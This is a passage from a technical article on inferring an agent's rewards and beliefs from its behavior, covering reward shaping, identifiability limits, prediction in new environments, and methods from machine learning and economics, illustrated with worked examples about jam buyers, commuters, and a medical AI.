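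*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − γ × (average of Φ over the next state)

This change is called *reward shaping*. It doesn't affect behavior because the added terms cancel along any path. Each step subtracts γ times the Φ of the next state, and the following step, which counts for γ times as much, adds it back. Only the Φ of the starting state is left, which the agent can't change.

Suppose someone walks home from the office either through a park or along a street, and γ is 0.9. In the first account, entering the park is worth 2, taking the street is worth 1, and the rest of either walk is worth 0. In the second account, entering the park is worth 11, walking out of it is worth −10, and the other rewards are the same. The second is a shaped version of the first, with Φ = −10 for the park and 0 everywhere else. The park route is still worth 2 in total, because 11 − 0.9 × 10 = 2. With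 β = 1, both accounts therefore predict that the walker takes the park 73% of the time.

The two accounts lead to different predictions if the park gate starts to stick and opens only half the time. In the first account, the extra attempts carry no penalty, so the park is still worth 2. In the second, every attempt carries a penalty of 10, so the value of the park route falls to about −5.4. The first walker will still choose the park 73% of the time, while the second almost never will.

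Kang traces the full result to work by economists in 2002 and machine-learning researchers in 2021. If the transitions and discount factor are known, two reward functions lead to the same softmax behavior if and only if they differ by shaping. The ambiguity is therefore much narrower than Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and new environments can reduce it, as the sticking gate does. Similar limits apply when several agents interact. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) notes that the complete rewards generally can't be recovered even from infinite data, and tries to overcome this by having the learner vary the other agent's environment.

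### Predicting an agent in a new environment

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an AI agent that always takes the action it expects to be best, by a measure of success the observer knows. The agent's beliefs about what each action does are exactly right in its training environment, which Bellot and colleagues call being *grounded*. Its beliefs about other environments may still be wrong, and the observer can't see them.

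Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients have a particular blood-pressure reading. Treatment 0 makes half of these patients healthy, and treatment 1 all of them. Among the other 60%, each treatment works for a third. Then every patient starts taking a second drug that causes the same blood-pressure reading. Which treatment will the AI choose?

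The AI may not choose treatment 1, because the 40% may differ from the other patients in ways that nobody recorded, such as fitness. Their results therefore don't show how the others would respond with the same reading. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that the AI could hold, both of which make the same predictions about everything in training. In one, treatment 1 would now make 80% of patients healthy and treatment 0 only 20%, while in the other, treatment 1 would help 40% and treatment 0 would help 80%.

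Among the 40% with known results, treatment 1 helps an extra 20% of all patients. The other 60% might all be helped only by treatment 1 or only by treatment 0, so the AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage could be anything from −40 (20 − 60) to +80 (20 + 60) percentage points. If the reading had been common enough in training, the unknown patients would have been too few to reverse the result, and the observer could have ruled out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for ruling out an action this way. They also show that the range narrows if the observer knows that the system is grounded in several environments.

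With other changes, the observer can't rule out any action by the AI, however much training data the observer has. This happens, for example, when the AI learns that something about blood pressure will be different, but not what. The observer also can't find out whether the AI thinks its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group.

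Uncertainty about goals makes prediction harder. Suppose the AI is pursuing its own notion of health, which agrees with the recorded one in at least 90% of the cases recorded as healthy. The guaranteed lower limit on treatment 1's advantage then falls from −40 to −64 points. If the two notions could be unrelated, the limit falls to −100, the lowest possible value, and so rules nothing out.

These limits come from missing observations, but Armstrong and Mindermann's limit does not. An observer who watches the medical AI treat patients on the second drug will soon learn which treatment it prefers. Watching for longer won't show whether the AI wants those patients to recover, unless the observer assumes something about how the AI turns what it wants into actions.

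### Objections and replies

People work out what others want every day, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as sensible behavior. They call these *normative assumptions* and say that observation alone can't supply them. On this view, people's everyday success is compatible with the theorem, but a machine without those assumptions might fail where a child succeeds.

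An analyst could rule out some implausible planner-reward pairs by excluding the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy planners by name. This would take very little information, but it would leave endless variations, such as a planner that is indifferent on only one day of the week. Excluding them all would require a general description of a believable planner, which would itself be a normative assumption.

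The analyst could also ask the shopper what she wants. Her answer is useful evidence if she is honest and knows what she wants, but answering is another action, and a planner can connect any reward function to any answer. People are also poor judges of their own biases. If Alice were a computer program, the analyst could read her code and easily see whether it estimated her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behavior. The analyst would still have to be sure that a variable called "chance of winning" really meant that, and a brain doesn't have labeled variables.

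Someone who only wants to predict behavior can ignore the problem, since all compatible pairs lead to the same predictions. An analyst who wants to help or influence the agent has to deal with it. Suppose an advertisement doubles the shopper's purchases of expensive jam. Under one pair, she wants more jam whenever she has seen the advertisement, so showing it serves her wants. Under another, her wants haven't changed and the advertisement is overriding them, which is how Armstrong and Mindermann use their framework to describe manipulation. The analyst can't tell from sales figures which pair is right.

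The half-maximal bound may also seem too pessimistic, because real analysts usually know more than it assumes. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose calculating how much harm the remaining ambiguity could do in a particular use, then choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose the analyst assumes that the shopper who takes A 80% of the time loses at most 0.1 per choice on average, compared with always taking the better jam. If A is better, she loses the difference on 20% of her choices, so A can be better by at most 0.5. If B is better, she loses it on 80% of them, so B can be better by at most 0.125. If a robot always buys A for her, she therefore loses at most 0.125 per jar, even if B is better.

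The result of this calculation depends entirely on the limit of 0.1, which is an assumption about her planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) makes the same point about methods that use behavior alone, and proposes also collecting behavior on tasks with known rewards.

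## Assumptions and data that make joint inference possible

An analyst needs assumptions or data beyond a record of someone's behavior to infer both what that person wants and where their beliefs are wrong. Researchers have tried observing people on tasks where the goal is clear, assuming that people make only certain kinds of mistakes, measuring beliefs separately, and fixing some rewards in advance. Any of these can narrow many explanations down to one. But if the assumption behind the method is wrong, the analyst may get a wrong answer that fits the data perfectly.

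### One detour, two explanations

A commuter can drive to work over a bridge in 10 minutes or along the coast in 16. She takes the coast road on 88% of mornings. She may believe that roadworks, which ended long ago, still often block the bridge and would add 20 minutes to the drive, or she may just like the coast.

Let *p* be the probability she gives to a blocked bridge, and let *v* be the number of extra minutes she would gladly spend to drive along the coast. If she follows the softmax choice rule with β = 0.5 per minute, then

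log odds of taking the coast road = 0.5 × (20*p* + *v* − 6)

where 6 is the extra driving time. Choosing the coast road 88% of the time means log odds of 2, so 20*p* + *v* has to equal 10. She may expect a blocked bridge half the time and not care about the view (*p* = 0.5, *v* = 0), or she may know that the bridge is open and value the view at 10 minutes (*p* = 0, *v* = 10). Any mixture of the two along that line fits equally well. So does a commuter who is certain that the bridge is blocked and dislikes the coast (*p* = 1, *v* = −10).

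An additional observation can separate the explanations, but only with a further assumption:

| Added observation | If she has the false belief | If she likes the coast | What the analyst has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees a live picture of the open bridge before leaving | Takes the coast road 5% of the time | Takes it 88% of the time | She trusts the picture |
| A dull inland road, also 16 minutes, replaces the coast road | Takes the inland road 88% of the time | Takes it 5% of the time | Her belief about the bridge stays the same, and she has no liking for the inland road |
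| Someone asks her how often the bridge is blocked | "Half the time" | "Never" | She answers honestly and acts on the same number |

If both explanations are partly true, with *p* = 0.25 and *v* = 5, the picture would reduce her use of the coast road to 38%, so the analyst could also measure how much each contributes. But if she still takes the coast road 88% of the time after seeing the picture, she may like the coast or suspect the picture is old. All three observations also fit a reversed planner, under which she wants to waste time and reliably chooses what she wants less.

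The commuter also crosses the bridge on 12% of mornings and finds it open. Assuming she learns from experience, a false belief is the more likely explanation if she detours less often after these crossings.

The explanation matters to a city deciding whether to put up a "Bridge open" sign. The sign would nearly empty the coast road if drivers have the false belief, but would do nothing if they like the view. Testing a model on more ordinary mornings can't settle this, because both explanations predict 88%. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on travel choices, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a flexible reward function can absorb the effects of unavailable roads, errors in recording routes, and congestion, and they find that evidence from actual interventions is still limited.

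### Tasks with known rewards

Replacing the coast road with the inland road helps because a liking for the coast can no longer explain the detour, which leaves only the belief. Similarly, if an analyst knows what a person wants on some tasks, the person's behavior on those tasks shows how they turn wants into actions. The analyst can then infer what the person wants on other tasks from how they act.

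Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated agents that moved around a grid where seven squares had rewards or penalties. One agent planned perfectly. The others looked only a few steps ahead, discounted the future inconsistently, or had too much or too little confidence that their moves would succeed. Each agent also had a noisy version, making 12 agents in total.

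A neural network modeled the agent's planning. One method trained the network on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then searched for the rewards that best explained the agent's behavior in 1,000 others. A second method used no known rewards and assumed that the real agent was close to optimal. It trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. Both methods assumed that an agent plans the same way on every grid.

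Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much true reward someone would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. They also tested how often each method predicted an agent's moves after the walls of the grid had changed. Ranges in the table cover two ways of training:

| Method | Reward earned, average for all agents | Reward earned, optimal agent | Moves predicted, optimal agent |
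|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Start near optimal and learn both | 85–86% | 86–89% | 63–64% |
| Learn both without that start | −4% to 3% | −4% to 3% | 63–72% |
| Assume a softmax agent | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Assume an optimal agent | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Assume a nearly optimal agent, with exact planning | 72% | 98% | 26% |

Without known rewards or a near-optimal start, the method couldn't distinguish an agent that maximizes a reward function from one that minimizes its opposite, and the rewards it inferred were useless. Yet one version of it predicted the optimal agent's moves better than any other method did. An analyst who judged the methods by their predictions would have chosen one that had learned nothing about what the agent wanted. (The exact planner's low score for prediction is less damning than it looks, because a square often has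 several equally good moves.)

Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural network's inaccurate planning hurt performance more than learning the biases helped it. This was true for all six agents without noise, for which exact planning did better than learning from known rewards. But exact planning scored only 9% for two of the noisy agents, so its advantage depended on the agent being close to what the method assumed.

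Those results now look dated because *Supervised Reward Inference* reports nearly the best possible performance on the same benchmark without a planner. One network summarizes the task from examples of behavior, and another uses the summary to predict the reward in any state. The training data pair behavior with known rewards, so the behavior doesn't have to be sensible and could even consist of gestures.

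With enough data, this method makes the best possible prediction from the behavior, but that prediction can still differ from the true reward. Suppose 70% of the training commuters who take the coast road 88% of the time have the false belief, and the other 30% value the view at 10 minutes. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is that each of them values the view at 3 minutes, which is wrong for all of them.

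The method also requires that the relationship between behavior and rewards stay the same after training. In a city where 90% of such commuters like the view, the best prediction would be 9 minutes, but the trained network would still predict 3. The commuters' behavior would look exactly as it did in training, so the analyst could detect the error only by collecting some known rewards in the new city.

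Even the rewards treated as known are partly assumed, because someone who agrees to drive as fast as possible may still take the coast road for the view. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that people probably have different biases on different tasks, so a planner learned from how people park a car may not describe how they choose a pension.

### Inferring what people think their actions do

A more restrictive approach allows only one kind of mistake, a false belief about how the world responds to actions. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that a person acts almost optimally given that belief. They describe the value of action *a* in state *s* as

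*Q*(*s*, *a*) = average of [*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′)] over the next states *s*′ that the person expects

*R* is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and *V*(*s*′) is the value of the next state. This value is the logarithm of the sum of exp(*Q*(*s*′, *b*)) over the actions *b* available there. The person chooses among actions by the softmax rule.

Reddy and colleagues first observe people on tasks with known rewards. The researchers then look for the expected next states that make the observed actions most likely, while keeping the values consistent with the soft Bellman equation. The actual next states don't show what a person expected, because someone who misunderstands the controls expects things that don't happen. Once the method has estimated the person's beliefs, it can use them to infer rewards on new tasks.

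Behavior on a single task usually isn't enough to identify a person's internal model, even when the goal is known. If someone is trying to reach a target, their actions could be explained by a belief that every action leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues suggest using several tasks with different goals, since the same beliefs have to explain behavior on all of them. Alternatively, they suggest assuming that the person has only mixed up the controls, so that they expect each action to do what some available action really does. They found that the method could in principle work without known rewards, but that learning the correct beliefs then usually became too difficult.

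In simulations, a standard method inferred the wrong rewards when it assumed that the agents understood their environment, but it inferred accurate rewards when it used the beliefs that Reddy and colleagues had estimated. They also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which players try to land a spacecraft between two flags. The estimated beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. Software could then infer where a player was trying to go and choose an action that would take the spacecraft there under the real physics.

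The better fit doesn't prove that the players held those beliefs. Slow reactions could also make them fire a thruster at the wrong time, and a model that omits reaction times might fit these errors with a strange belief about thrusters. Slowing the game down would help distinguish the two, because it should reduce errors from slow reactions more than errors from wrong beliefs about the controls. Reddy and colleagues also assume that beliefs stay fixed, which becomes less plausible as players practice.

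### Inferring beliefs and costs together

*Inverse rational control* does not require known rewards. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) describes animals as "rational but not optimal", meaning that they choose the best actions according to their own, possibly mistaken, model of the world. The analyst sees the state of the world and the animal's actions, but not what the animal senses or believes.

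Kwon and colleagues first train a neural network to act well for every combination of believed physics, sensory noise and rewards in a chosen family. They then search for the combination that makes the animal's actions most likely. Because the animal's sensations are hidden, they repeatedly simulate what the animal might have sensed, given the current estimates, and use those simulations to improve the estimates.

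Kwon and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents and recovered the agents' true settings. But these agents were all rational under their own internal models, so the test can't show whether real animals are rational under theirs.

If they aren't, the estimates can go wrong in several ways. Suppose an animal walks along a line toward a hidden target. The targets' positions average zero and have a variance of 1. The animal senses a reading, *o*, equal to the true position plus noise with a variance of 1. Its best estimate is *o*/2. But the animal uses a mental shortcut that moves its estimate only half as far from zero as it should, so it walks to *o*/4. It has no false beliefs about the targets or its senses, and walking takes no effort.

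An analyst who assumes that the animal is rational under its own model can explain its behavior in at least three ways:

| Explanation | Estimate | Truth | Predicted variance when a target is repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its senses are noisier | Noise variance of 3 | 1 | 0.19 |
| It thinks the targets are closer together | Believed variance of 1/3 | 1 | 0.06 |
| It dislikes walking | Squared distance costs as much as squared error | No cost | 0.06 |

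The actual variance on repeated targets is 0.06, so a double-pass test would rule out the noisier senses. This works because Kwon and colleagues use the same value for the animal's actual sensory noise and its belief about that noise. But a model with one value for both can't represent people who ignore some of their own noise, as the participants studied by Herce Castañón and colleagues did.

The other two explanations predict every detail of the animal's behavior in this task, so the analyst would get a perfect fit and report either a belief or a cost that the animal doesn't have. Making accuracy four times as valuable would help, because an animal that disliked walking would then go to 0.4*o*, while one with the false belief or a fixed shortcut would still go to *o*/4. To tell the shortcut from the false belief, the analyst could observe how widely the animal searches before it has sensed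 anything.

An analyst could instead include the shortcut in the definition of rationality. *Frugal inference for control* models agents that are penalized for the information in their beliefs, so they balance that penalty against accuracy and effort. Adding such penalties makes a model more realistic but also creates more ways to explain the same behavior.

### Restrictions from economics

The number of unknowns grows quickly when choices have consequences later. With ten states and two actions, a complete record of behavior supplies 10 probabilities, one for each state, but the analyst may have to infer 20 rewards, 180 believed probabilities of moving between states, and a discount factor. Rawat and Rust describe several restrictions that economists use to compensate for having more unknowns than known probabilities.

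An economist can assume the rewards and infer the beliefs, as Anderson and colleagues did in a 2025 study of professional tennis players. They assumed that a server wants only to win the current game, so winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. By also restricting the form of the beliefs, they could infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained the players' suboptimal choices. But if a player was also saving energy for later games, they would mistake that for a distorted belief. Inferred beliefs that changed with the importance of the game would be a warning sign of this error.

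The opposite approach is to fix the beliefs and infer the rewards. Economists do this by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, which economists can estimate from records. For the commuter, this means setting *p* to zero, because the bridge is always open. The analyst then concludes that she values the view at 10 minutes, even if she doesn't care about it at all. Rawat and Rust point out that methods implicitly make the same assumption if they learn rewards directly from recorded changes of state without modeling beliefs.

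Even when a person's beliefs are correct, many reward functions fit the same behavior. Economists often choose among them by assuming they know the reward for one action, called an *anchor action*, in each state. In a 2026 study of serialized fiction, Lee, Sudhir and Wang assumed that a reader who stops gets zero reward from then on, which let them work out what reading the next episode was worth.

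A wrong anchor won't make the fit worse. An analyst who wrongly assumed that leaving the park was worth 0 to the person walking home would still predict the person's usual choices perfectly. The mistake would show up only when the gate started to stick.

Observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can replace the anchor. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that this determines the rewards up to a constant, provided the analyst knows the person's beliefs in both. If no single reward function fits both environments, something in the model is wrong. For example, if the commuter takes the coast road 88% of the time on ordinary mornings but 5% after seeing the picture, a fixed liking for the coast can't explain both figures.

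The most convincing test is to predict how people will respond to a change before looking at what they did. Rawat and Rust mention studies in which economists estimated a model from a control group and accurately predicted the behavior of people who received a new policy or treatment. Some such predictions don't require identifying a unique reward function, because every reward function that fits the data gives the same prediction. Success in one experiment supports the model for similar changes, but a different change may depend on a part of the model that the experiment didn't test.

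These methods still do little to separate false beliefs from poor planning. Rawat and Rust note that there is relatively little work on whether people make suboptimal choices because they cannot optimize or because they hold irrational beliefs.

### When biases make rewards easier to infer

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a biased agent can reveal more about its rewards than a perfectly rational one, if the analyst knows exactly what the bias is.

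One of their examples is a grid with a large reward on the far side of a hole and a small reward nearby. A rational agent always goes around the hole to the large reward, whether the small one is worth 1 or 0. An agent that plans only five steps ahead goes to the small reward if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth 0. So only the shortsighted agent's behavior reveals which of the two values the small reward has.

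Random choices can be informative for a similar reason. A shopper who always buys the same one of two jams reveals which she prefers, but not by how much. If she follows the softmax rule and the analyst knows β, the analyst can also infer how strong her preference is from how often she buys each jam.

Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments, including optimism, shortsightedness and softmax noise. With enough data, every kind except a distorted view of gains and losses had at least one setting that made the agent's rewards easier to infer than a rational agent's. They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible sets of rewards. The driver's behavior revealed about half of the information needed to identify the correct set when it planned three steps ahead, but less than 1% when it planned seven steps ahead.

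Using the wrong model can be worse than ignoring the behavior. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds on whether the commuter likes the coast or doesn't care about it, and assumes she knows the bridge is open. Under that assumption, she would take the coast road on any morning with probability 88% if she likes the coast and 5% if she doesn't care about it. After seeing her take it twice, the analyst puts the odds at about 345 to 1 that she likes the coast. If she actually believes the bridge is closed, the analyst would have done better to keep the original even odds.

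Chan and colleagues found the same problem when they modeled biased agents as rational but noisy. The resulting inferences could be worse than the analyst's starting guess. However, an imperfect model of the bias often gave much better results than assuming softmax noise, whether the analyst knew the kind of bias but not its strength or used the wrong model of shortsightedness for a shortsighted agent.

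It isn't clear how far this tolerance for error extends. In Chan and colleagues' random environments, the true reward function was always one of 64 possibilities, so a slightly wrong model could still pick the right one. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites work by Hong and colleagues (2023) showing that when actions vary continuously, a tiny error in the model of behavior can cause a very large error in the inferred rewards. Chan and colleagues used simulations because they couldn't look up a real person's reward function. Researchers who test these methods on people have to find out what those people want some other way, and if that answer is also wrong, the test may not reveal the method's error.
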